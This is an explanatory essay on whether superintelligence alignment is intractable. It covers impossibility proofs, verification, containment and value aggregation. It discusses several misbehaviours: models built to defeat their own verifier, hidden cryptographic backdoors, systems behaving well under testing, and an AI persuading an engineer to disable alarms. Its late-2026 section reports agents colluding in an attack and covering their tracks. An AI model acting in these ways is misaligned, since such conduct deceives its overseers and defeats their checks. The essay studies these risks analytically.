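# If superintelligence cannot be reliably aligned: the case for and against relying on many diverse AI systems

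## What superintelligence alignment is and what "intractable" could mean

Superintelligence alignment is the problem of getting AI systems far more capable than people to act as people intend. Nobody has solved it. Some researchers think nobody will solve it in time, and others think nobody can. Some of these researchers propose to respond by building many AI systems with different aims, so that each limits what the others can do. If nobody can reliably align a superintelligence, is it safer to have many than one? The answer depends on what "can" means, because researchers have at least four different obstacles in mind, and on what counts as "many", which is not obvious.

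### Superintelligence and alignment

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", social skills included. He allowed that it could be a network of computers, but he excluded companies and the scientific community because they do many things worse than a single person does, such as holding a conversation in real time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a stricter standard. Under its definition, a superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a system may consist of millions of copies running at once. For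 most purposes, it is enough to use what the two definitions share, which is that a superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This excludes programs that excel at only one task, such as playing Go.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as the relevant people intend, including in situations nobody trained or tested it on. Much of the difficulty is in making it reliable. A system that makes one decision a second and gets one in a billion wrong fails about once every 32 years, but a thousand such systems produce a failure about every twelve days. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that even a tiny failure rate matters when people use a system millions of times, or when a failing system can copy itself.

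A system can obey an instruction without sharing the aim behind it. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes the order literally stops in the middle of the highway. A car with some common sense pulls over onto the shoulder. A car that tries to infer the passenger's aim drives to the next rest stop, guessing that the passenger needs a toilet. A fourth car stops at the gym without any order because the passenger could use a workout, and the passenger is then no longer in control.

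A system can also share its operator's aim and still be unsafe. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls a system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is narrower than the definition above because it concerns only motive. Christiano accepts that such a system will make mistakes. It may buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

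Safety concerns what happens in the world, so a system can be aligned without being safe, or safe without being aligned. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system did what people wanted, given their intentions and knowledge at the time, and later harm from transformers would not change that. A system with bad aims may also do no damage, and supporters of the fallback rely on this possibility. They hope that systems that do not fully share human aims will still do little harm, because other systems block them or because they gain more by cooperating, just as an employee who does not care about the firm still works for the wages.

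### Four claims that share a name

Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as observing that people use the word "impossible" in two ways. Sometimes they mean that something has been mathematically proven impossible from stated axioms, and sometimes they mean "I can't see any way to do that." People use "intractable" at least as loosely. It can refer to four different claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the other three.

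Suppose an electricity company wants to hand control of the national grid to a superintelligent AI. The AI would decide which power stations run, where the current flows and which districts lose power when supply falls short. Before switching it on, the company wants to know that it will act as intended.

Several researchers have offered proofs that alignment is undecidable, meaning that no single program can correctly determine, for every AI system, whether it is aligned. If these proofs are correct, the company cannot buy a program that would correctly judge any controller it was given. Its engineers might still be able to prove that their own controller is aligned, by building it from parts simple enough to prove things about. The proof might be short, everyone might agree on what the controller should do, and the engineers might finish before the launch. Similarly, no program can tell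 for every other program whether it will ever stop running, yet anyone can see that a loop that counts to ten will stop. It is reasonable to doubt that a superintelligence could be built from such simple parts, but undecidability alone does not show that it can't be.

A separate problem is that a decidable question can take too much computation to answer. Suppose the grid has 300 switches, each open or closed, and the controller's behaviour depends only on their positions. The company could then test the controller by checking what it does in every arrangement of the switches. But there are 2^300 arrangements, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody disagrees about the target and the company knows the method, but it can't check that many arrangements. Cleverer methods often avoid looking at every arrangement. But as Großmann notes, verifying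 even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means there is no known method that is fast on every instance.

Alignment can also require too much communication. With thirty districts, there are about a billion combinations that the controller might cut off. An official who judged one combination per second, without sleep, would need 34 years to say which are acceptable. In practice, the official's answers would follow a pattern, which a controller could learn from a small sample. The argument that alignment requires too much communication therefore depends on how much of human preference follows such a pattern.

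The proofs about undecidability and about how much computation a problem requires are worst-case results. They apply to the hardest instances of a problem and don't establish how hard a typical or carefully chosen instance is. Großmann acknowledges this but still puts both kinds of difficulty under the heading "not solvable", which obscures a practical difference. More computing power helps when a problem requires a lot of computation, but it can't make an undecidable problem decidable.

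Even if the company had a perfect checker that could report within a minute whether the controller meets any written specification, someone would still have to write the specification. In a shortage, the aluminium smelter and the households both want the power, while the environment ministry would rather keep the coal plant off and let both go without. If no rule is acceptable to all of them, there is no single target to align to, and the checker has nothing to check against. Großmann splits this difficulty into deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want, and keeping up as their wants change. He adds that the AI system may itself cause the change. After some years of cheap power at night, the households will be used to doing their washing then, and they will judge the controller by their new habits.

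People can disagree about the best outcome while nearly everyone still agrees about the worst ones. Those who quarrel over which district should lose power first still agree that the controller should not black out the whole country for a month. Someone whose main worry is catastrophe needs agreement only about the worst outcomes. Großmann replies that nobody can list the catastrophes in advance, because in a complex society small changes can build up and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw.

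The remaining claim is that alignment is solvable, but not in the time available. A method exists, it is affordable and the target is clear, but the engineers need thirty years to find the method and the company will switch the controller on in three. Yudkowsky has held a view of this kind. In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, he thought it more likely that people could solve the problem but wouldn't get around to it in time than that it was beyond human ability. He said he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if there were 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure. The institute he co-founded wants the world to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment, a position that Großmann quotes in order to criticise it. This demand makes sense as a pause only if time is the obstacle, because if alignment is impossible in principle, it amounts to a permanent ban.

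The four claims also have different implications for the choice between one system and many. If there is no single target, several systems that serve different groups seem like a natural response. The smelter and the households could each have a controller, and the controllers could bargain. The effort of checking counts against this, since the company would have to check every controller and how the controllers affect one another. If time is short, rival systems might provide more of it by holding each other back, or competition between their makers might reduce it. Undecidability favours neither option, because several programs running together form one larger program, and the lack of a universal test applies to that program too.

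### From singleton to plural ecosystem

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, named one end of the range a singleton, which he defined as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom argued that a singleton could end arms races. But he also pointed out that when one state goes bad, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform, whereas if a singleton goes bad, there are no other states to do this.

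A plural ecosystem is at the other end, with many AI systems that have different makers, designs or aims, none of which can overpower the rest combined. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, describes cases in between, such as a few governments each running a national AI project. According to the essay, both ends are dangerous. Central control can lock in one set of values, and it gives attackers a single target. Wide distribution gives many actors the means for biological and cyber attacks, and creates a constant risk that somebody attempts a takeover.

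You can't tell where a world lies on this range by counting its programs. Suppose the electricity company, uneasy about relying on one controller, installs a hundred, one for each region, all copies of the same model. A broken computer in one region no longer affects the others. But if the model misreads a rare kind of winter storm, all hundred copies misread it at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a flaw.

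The copies also have the same aims, and Bostrom observed that a singleton can form without a ruler if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to want the same things. Genewein and colleagues sketch an AI society of this sort, in which huge collectives of fairly uniform agents constantly share knowledge and cooperate closely, and they compare it to the Borg of *Star Trek*. They also sketch a society of extremely diverse systems that organise themselves through market-like competition, which is the only one of the two that could be a plural ecosystem.

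It is only a candidate, because diversity is not enough either. Bostrom's world republic contains many people with conflicting goals, but it is still a singleton because one authority governs them all. A hundred controllers from a hundred makers would also be a singleton if one of them could shut down the other ninety-nine.

Yampolskiy considers it unnecessary to compare one AI system with many. He argues that several systems are harder to make safe than one, so a proof that nobody can make one safe would also show that nobody can make several safe. This inference holds if a group is safe only when every member is. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) reject that premise in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. Their proposal, managed misalignment, accepts that AI systems are imperfectly aligned and uses the differences between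 them as checks. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) compares this idea to the resilience of natural ecosystems. Großmann argues that alignment does not carry over from parts to whole, so individually aligned systems can form a harmful group. His argument weakens any quick inference from members to group, including Yampolskiy's, but it gives no positive reason to expect that misaligned systems will form a safe group.

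### AI in December 2026

Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match an ordinary person across the board. The leading developers' public models score similarly. On Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of anonymous models, Google's best model had 1527 points in the week of 16 to 22 November, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Meta's had 1511, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 1503, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 1488. On the usual scale for such points, the 39-point gap between Google and Kimi means that voters would prefer Google's answer about 56% of the time. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, gives Anthropic and OpenAI identical model scores. These figures cover only public models, and Arena's partly reflect taste, so the gaps between the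 companies' unreleased models could be larger. Developers now run very large numbers of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately organised themselves, and some 700 of them joined an attack on another AI company. Alignment methods remain imperfect across the industry. Using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluation group METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including active attempts to cover their tracks, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

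## Proofs that no general test for alignment exists

The proofs that no universal test exists for the electricity company's controllers build on a result from the 1930s about the simpler question of whether a program will ever finish running.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Even short programs can be hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that searches the even numbers from four upwards for a number that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it performs a forbidden action, which the paper pictures as opening a safe. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Until somebody proves or refutes it, nobody knows whether the program will ever open the safe.

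The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no single program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then a programmer could write a second program, G, that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G then does the opposite, looping forever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if H's answer is "runs forever". When G is given its own code, H's answer is about G itself, and G does the opposite. H is therefore wrong about G, so H can't exist.

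*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares a general test for alignment to a library catalogue that is supposed to record, for every book, whether its author will write a sequel. One author looks up the entry for her own book and does the opposite, so the catalogue can't contain a correct entry for that book.

The limit is one-sided. Running a program until it stops proves that it stops, but a program that has run for a million steps might still stop at the next one. Pérez-Acle compares this to waiting for a kettle, which can confirm that it boils but never that it won't. The same holds for prohibitions. Watching a program will eventually expose any violation it commits, but can't prove that it will never commit one.

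In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to program behaviour in general. By Rice's theorem, a property is undecidable if it depends only on a program's behaviour (which outputs it gives for which inputs) and if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as being shorter than a thousand lines, which are often easy to check.

Suppose a tester could tell, for every program, whether it ever sends a forbidden command to the grid. Take any harmless program P and write a new program that runs P in isolation and then sends the forbidden command. The new program sends the command if and only if P stops, so the tester could determine whether any such P stops, which Turing proved impossible. Once somebody has specified which outputs are acceptable, alignment is also a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack,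 so by Rice's theorem no general test for it exists.

### A model that does the opposite of the verdict

Melo and colleagues make the same point with an AI model, using assumptions that strongly favor the company. They suppose that a program, the judge, takes an input and an output and correctly reports whether the output is acceptable, and that every input has at least one acceptable output. They also suppose that the company has a verifier, which takes the code of any model and the judge's code, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the judge would accept the model's output on every possible input.

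An engineer can use this verifier to build a model that it misclassifies. The engineer starts with a model whose outputs are always acceptable, then adds a copy of the verifier and a special rule for one chosen input. On that input, the new model copies its own code from the computer's memory and runs the verifier on that code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model gives an output that the judge rejects, so the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is "misaligned", the model gives an acceptable output, as it does on every other input, so that verdict is wrong too.

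This model only needs to be able to run the verifier, so the theorem applies to simple programs as much as to a superintelligence. The model doesn't have to be enormous either. Pérez-Acle proves that any n-bit set of rules that never passes a forbidden program also fails to pass some permitted program of about n bits. The company could refuse any controller that contains a copy of its verifier, but that wouldn't exclude all such models, because no program can recognise every disguised copy of another.

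Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs written to contradict their own checker, and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This suggests that the contradiction in these proofs rarely arises by accident. But random programs are not trained neural networks, so the simulations don't show how hard the company's own controller would be to check.

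### From predicting harm to controlling AI

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply Turing's argument to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They imagine a function that takes any program and its input and decides whether running the program will harm humans. They then describe a program that runs another program in isolation and, if that one stops, carries out a procedure that harms humans. Predicting whether the first program does harm is the same as predicting whether the second one stops, so whether a program will harm humans is also undecidable.

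They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence. This assumes that a superintelligence is a machine that can simulate any program, takes input as complex as the state of the world, and has at least one way of harming people. It also relies on a strict definition of containment, under which a control strategy must stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act in all other cases. A strategy that also blocks some harmless actions fails this definition, even if nobody ever gets hurt. For example, switching the machine off doesn't count as containment, but only because it prevents harmless actions too.

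The useful strategies lie between switching a machine off and governing it by exact predictions. A gatekeeper needs a list that somebody can check, containing every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Pérez-Acle argues that it does not need a verdict on every program. The electricity company needs only one good controller, so it can reject many safe ones that nobody can prove safe.

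Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach, arguing that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, works only for very restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. In their view, a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. This is a serious practical objection, but it is not part of the theorem. They add that a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose programming language. This matters less, because some programs in such languages are easy to verify, such as a loop that counts to ten.

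Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) present the impossibility of full control as the reason to adopt their proposal for managed misalignment. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* is the journal version of that proposal. The proof is in the accompanying *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*. It concerns whether an AI agent converges, meaning that its outputs eventually settle into a stable pattern for every input.

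For any program M and input x, the paper constructs an agent that simulates M running on x. If the simulation stops, the agent gives the same output from then on. If it never stops, the agent's outputs keep changing. So the agent converges exactly when M stops, and a general test for convergence would solve the halting problem. This is a valid argument that no test works for all agents. But the paper extends the conclusion to "any LLM AI agent". If this means that each agent is unpredictable, the construction does not support it, because an agent that answers "no" to everything converges.

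Convergence is also different from alignment. A controller can converge on cutting off a hospital every night, or never converge because it keeps alternating between two equally good routes for the current. This proof therefore rules out a different test from the one the company wanted, but the conclusion that no general test for alignment exists still holds because Rice's theorem also covers alignment.

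Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues infer from the same proof that "steering an AI behaviour is equally impossible for exactly the same reason". This does not follow, and their own agent is a counterexample. If a counter is added that replaces the agent's output with a fixed value after a million steps, the output will stop changing whether or not M stops, and whoever adds the counter doesn't need to know whether M stops. Similarly, someone who can't predict a chess program's next move can still make it play only legal moves by rejecting all the others.

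They also appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. They argue that a sufficiently general AI will run into such statements and behave unpredictably, and that any system built to constrain it has the same limitation. But the theorem does not show that the safety of a particular controller is unprovable. And a constraint like the counter works without a proof of everything the controller might do.

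The claim by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues is easier to defend on a weaker reading. Their abstract rules out only "full" control and leaves room for "some degree of soft controllability", and their experiments depend on agents changing one another's positions. No method can guarantee any desired behaviour from every possible agent, but this is not a reason to rely on many systems in particular. If steering were impossible, managed misalignment would fail too, because it relies on people or friendly AI systems to counteract harmful ones.

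### Finite computers

The theorems of Turing and Rice concern idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, and therefore a finite number of possible states. Without outside interference, a program on it either stops or returns to an earlier state and then repeats itself forever, and in principle somebody could go through the states to see which happens. Melo and colleagues note that one can also check a neural network that computes each answer in a fixed number of steps. If its input is L bits long, a checker can try all 2^L inputs and run the judge on every output.

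Checking every case, however, would take too long. The grid's 300 switches, which hold less information than forty characters of plain text, give about 2 × 10^90 cases. A computer that checked a billion billion cases per second would need more than 10^64 years to check them all.

A time limit doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose the company cares only about what a controller does in its first T steps. If a checker could always predict this correctly in far fewer than T steps, a controller could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted before the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always correct therefore needs about as long as it takes to run the program.

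Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete. For problems of this kind, a single counterexample quickly refutes a false claim, but no known method quickly confirms every true one. The proof turns any logical formula with yes-or-no variables into a system that behaves safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The system is safe on every input only if the formula is true for all values of its variables, and checking that is a classic coNP-complete problem. Yao assumes that the system is flexible enough to implement any such rule, and that "safe" means never causing a catastrophe on any input.

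Yao claims that the result survives if people tolerate some errors, but the theorem requires the tolerance to be smaller than the system's smallest possible nonzero error rate. For a controller with 300 equally likely input bits, that rate is one error in 2 × 10^90 cases, so the tolerance is practically zero. Yao then places a more realistic standard, one failure in a billion, inside the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. This is backwards, because by Yao's own formula the hard region shrinks as systems become more complex. About three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that a system meets the one-in-a-billion standard. Running them would be expensive but possible, provided that the tests resemble real use and the controller can't tell them from real use.

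The second condition is a real problem, and Yao cites it in defending worst-case analysis. A powerful system with bad aims would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, and might behave well until it found one. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But the hardness result is about the worst case among systems, and the company chooses which system to install. Even if a controller is good at finding dangerous inputs, its code is not necessarily one of the hard cases, unless the controller or its maker designed the code to hide something. Yao considers one such design, a backdoor that only a secret cryptographic key triggers. Finding it would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. The company has little hope of finding every backdoor itself, so its best defence is to refuse any controller that comes without a proof.

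Yao also argues that safe systems are so rare that training will almost never produce one. In a simulation of 50,000 random linear policies, which are very simple decision rules, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. That makes them rare but not vanishingly rare, and training is a directed search rather than a way of picking policies at random.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that an alignment checker can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A checker is sound if it never passes a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. One argument is that checking alignment is undecidable for systems that can run any program and NP-hard for ordinary neural networks. NP-hardness means that no method is fast in every case if the standard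 assumption P ≠ NP holds. Agarwal places deployed language models in the NP-hard group because they have limited memory and precision.

The other argument is that a fast checker can try only finitely many inputs, while alignment has to hold on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above some threshold. A system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Two systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no number in that gap can't tell which is aligned. But a checker that can read the code only has to compare the threshold with 0.05. The argument therefore applies to testers who see only outputs, and it leaves open what a checker could prove from the code. Agarwal's own example of a proof shows that a sorting program works on every possible list, even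 though there are infinitely many.

In the same paper, Agarwal tested how much reading the code can prove, using a tiny network with 32 hidden units trained to keep its output above 0.5 across a square region of inputs. A standard verification method calculated guaranteed bounds on the output for whole areas of the region, each containing infinitely many inputs. It certified areas covering up to 49% of the region, but for areas of 64% or more its bounds were too loose to show whether the output stayed above 0.5. Exact methods exist, but their running time can grow exponentially. Agarwal considers them practical for moderately sized parts, such as embedded controllers, but not for an entire large language model.

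Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers Melo and colleagues with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. The proof again relies on the halting problem. For any program, one can describe a completed run in logic as a table with one row for each step. The description specifies the first row and how each row follows from the one before, and it requires a row in which the program stops. A finite table fits this description if and only if the program stops. A general method for proving that no finite table fits would therefore also prove that a program never stops, and no such method exists.

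Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a checker can handle any single finite machine but that no checker can certify safety across all of them. The argument assumes that an AI system needs this wider guarantee because it may rebuild itself into any finite configuration. But the company's data centre has a maximum size, and any fixed maximum allows only finitely many configurations. The question is then decidable again, even if answering it would take an absurd amount of computation. Chess is also finite, but nobody can work through its roughly 10^44 positions. Even for a single machine, Gumbau Mezquita shows that checking can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. This hardness result assumes that the safety specification needs a very expressive logical language.

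Self-modification is a more serious worry, because a safe controller might rewrite itself into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no program can decide, for every system, whether the next modification will keep it safe. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, here applied to the property of staying safe, and assumes a way of modifying systems that makes at least one safe system unsafe. But a controller can keep changing and stay safe at every step if it may adopt a change only with a proof that the new version is safe, though it will have to give up improvements that nobody can prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita therefore goes too far in inferring that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have lasting certified safety.

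### Systems built to be provable

Melo and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from undecidability. They argue that if nobody can test arbitrary systems for alignment, engineers should build systems that don't need such a test. Engineers can start with a few components proved aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This produces an unlimited number of systems, each with its own proof. Programmers already build verified software this way, writing the code and the proof of its correctness together.

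A first requirement is that the system always finishes, because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. A language model is supposed to end its answer with a stop signal, but developers also cut it off after a fixed number of steps in case the signal never comes. An AI agent runs the model repeatedly inside a larger loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole system, and also a goal that includes a growing penalty for running longer, until the penalty outweighs any reward. The counter is safer because the penalty stops only a system that actually pursues the goal its designers wrote down, and we can't be sure that it does.

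Once every run has to end, the judge can filter the results. If it rejects an output, the system returns a stock output that the judge accepts, so the system satisfies the judge on every input, whatever model it contains. Even the model that does the opposite of the verdict on it becomes harmless, because the system replaces its bad output before anyone acts on it. Melo and colleagues compare this with constitutional classifiers, filters that block harmful answers from language models. But those filters learned what to block from examples, so they come without a guarantee.

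This approach works only if someone can write the judge. That is easy for some rules, such as that no power line may carry more current than it can bear. But if the rule is that no output may lead to harm, and the output is a program, the judge has to solve the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues proved undecidable. It can still reject every program that lacks a proof of safety, but then it will also reject many useful ones. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many acceptable steps. The approach also needs a safe stock output to fall back on. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a grid controller that does nothing during a storm may cause a blackout.

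The most developed version of this approach is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in a 2024 position paper. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For the grid, the world model might cover power lines, weather and demand, and the specification might limit the yearly probability of a national blackout to one in a million.

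None of the impossibility proofs rules this out, because the verifier doesn't have to judge every possible system. If it finds no proof for a particular controller, the company doesn't install that controller. Checking a finished proof is also much easier than finding one, so an untrusted superintelligence could search for the proof, and a small program that people fully understand could check every step. This weakens an argument by Gumbau Mezquita that applies to any plan to have AI systems supervise one another. He argues that any supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end.

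The proof is only as good as the specification and the world model. People would have to agree on a specification, which is hard when they want different things from the grid. The world model would also have to include every way the controller could do damage. If it included power lines and weather but not people, every step of the proof could be correct and the controller could still cause a blackout by persuading an engineer to switch off the alarms.

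## Whether there is one target to align to, and what agreement costs

A proof that the grid controller meets its specification is useful only if the people who depend on the grid can accept the specification. Großmann argues that "human values" cannot provide such a specification, because people's values conflict, are hard to observe and keep changing.

### Why human values do not fix a target

Even one person gives an AI several possible targets. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between aligning AI with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices show), ideal preferences (what they would choose if they were better informed), interests and values. Someone who heats an empty room all night reveals a preference for doing so, but might turn the heating off after seeing the bill, and has an interest in the cleaner air that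 would follow. An AI controlling the heating can serve any one of these targets and neglect the others.

Narrow technical targets also require a choice. Großmann gives the example of removing bias from language software. One group of researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge that the first is a harmful stereotype and the second is part of the word's meaning.

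Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system changes the values people judge it by. For example, people who deal with AI systems every day may gradually come to accept them acting more independently. A system can therefore do well by changing people's standards instead of meeting them. If a power company judges its AI controller by the number of complaints, the controller can do well by supplying reliable power, or by getting people so used to power cuts that they stop complaining.

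The company could avoid this by fixing the target in advance. Großmann himself recommends judging alignment against a target set beforehand, much as negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time. After thirty years, though, the controller would still be serving the preferences of people who have since moved away or changed their minds. His argument does show that human values don't determine a single, permanent target. But the company only needs a target that people find acceptable, and there may be many of those.

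### Majorities that go round in a circle

One way to find an acceptable target is to let people vote. Suppose that in a shortage the controller can give the power to the smelter, give it to the households, or keep the coal plant off so that both go without power. The three parties rank these options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter | Smelter gets power | Households get power | Coal plant stays off |
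| Households | Households get power | Coal plant stays off | Smelter gets power |
| Environment ministry | Coal plant stays off | Smelter gets power | Households get power |

Each of these rankings is understandable. The smelter's workers live in the households, the households see no point in burning coal for somebody else, and the ministry prefers the smelter to the households because the smelter at least pays for its emissions. Yet two of the three parties prefer powering the smelter to powering the households, two prefer powering the households to keeping the plant off, and two prefer keeping the plant off to powering the smelter. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so whatever the controller does, a majority would prefer something else.

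A cycle is a problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models on human judgements. A reward model gives each possible answer a score, and training favours answers with high scores. No scores can reproduce the cycle, because the smelter option would have to score higher than the household option, the household option higher than the coal option, and the coal option higher than the smelter option. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent what majorities prefer if and only if there is no cycle.

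If three voters each rank three options at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 6%. But a language model chooses among an enormous number of answers, and Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. They assume that voters draw their rankings independently from a distribution in which some options may be more popular than others. Real preferences can be more orderly. For example, majorities can't form a cycle if the only question is the price of electricity and every voter has a favourite price and likes other prices less the further they are from it.

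The same paper also describes a way around the problem, Nash learning from human feedback, in which two models compete to give the answer that more people prefer. When no answer beats all the others, the best strategy is to vary the answers, as in rock-paper-scissors. On the grid, the controller would choose each of the three options in a third of shortages. The parties might well accept that for shortages, which happen every winter, but it is less attractive for a one-time decision, such as whether to demolish the coal plant.

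In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) examines cycles that can arise even without voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the best-known result about combining preferences, shows that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a satisfactory ranking for society. Eckersley notes that some of its assumptions may not apply to AI systems, such as the assumption that the strength of different people's feelings can't be compared. He relies instead on population ethics, the study of how good it is for different numbers of people to exist at different levels of welfare.

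One of these cycles starts with a small, very happy population. Making these people slightly happier and adding many others whose lives are barely worth living doesn't seem to make the world worse, and neither does then sharing the welfare equally among everyone. But the result can be a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living, which most people consider worse than the small, happy population at the start. A single adviser would run into the same contradiction even if she only had to satisfy her own views.

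Großmann cites Eckersley for the claim that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement. Eckersley himself concludes, more practically, that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should be uncertain about their objectives. A system might leave some comparisons undecided, and he proves that it must leave at least two undecided in any cycle, because the other comparisons would settle a single undecided one. Or the system might assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every definite ranking violates at least one of the n comparisons in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each comparison add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more, which is one third for the three options on the grid.

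An undecided system still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could take the option most likely to be best if that option is clearly ahead, and otherwise ask a person, though in a power shortage there may be little time to ask. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents which are certain of their goals will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones will do so only to those who threaten a wide range of objectives. If he is right, a single system that is unsure of its aims might leave room for people who disagree, even without rivals to force it to.

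### What agreement costs

Instead of voting, the parties could talk until they agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much talking that would take.

In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, consider M objectives. One objective might be how well the hospitals are supplied, scored from 0 to 1. The score depends on the state of the world, and each objective has at most D possible states. The agents start with different private information and different beliefs about which states are likely. They take turns sending messages, such as the score they currently expect, and each agent updates its beliefs after every message. They have agreed when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by no more than a tolerance ε. The procedure may fail with probability at most δ.

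Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power can always agree after a number of messages of order

M N^2 D + M^3 N^7/(ε^2 δ^2).

"Of order" means the formula leaves out a constant factor. The term M N^2 D covers the messages that give the agents a common set of starting beliefs, and the other term covers the messages they need to agree from there. Going from 2 agents to 20 multiplies M N^2 D by 100 and the other term by ten million.

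This is an upper bound, so the agents might agree much sooner. If the state of the grid is the positions of its 300 switches, D is about 2 × 10^90, and a guarantee of agreement after that many messages is useless.

In the final version of the paper, Nayebi also proves that in the worst case any method of communication needs at least on the order of M N^2 log(1/ε) bits. This lower bound is measured in bits, while the upper bound counts messages, each of which may contain a number with infinitely many digits. The lower bound depends on D only for a narrower class of methods, in which each bit can shift the agents' beliefs by only a limited amount and the agents first establish common starting beliefs in a particular way.

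Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable depends on how many independent objectives those values consist of and how many agents have to agree on them, and the theorem doesn't establish either number. With ten objectives, twenty agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the general lower bound is about 27,000 bits (leaving out the constant factor), which is roughly a page of text. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous, for instance if people need a separate objective for every state of the world, or if everyone in a large country has to agree with everyone else.

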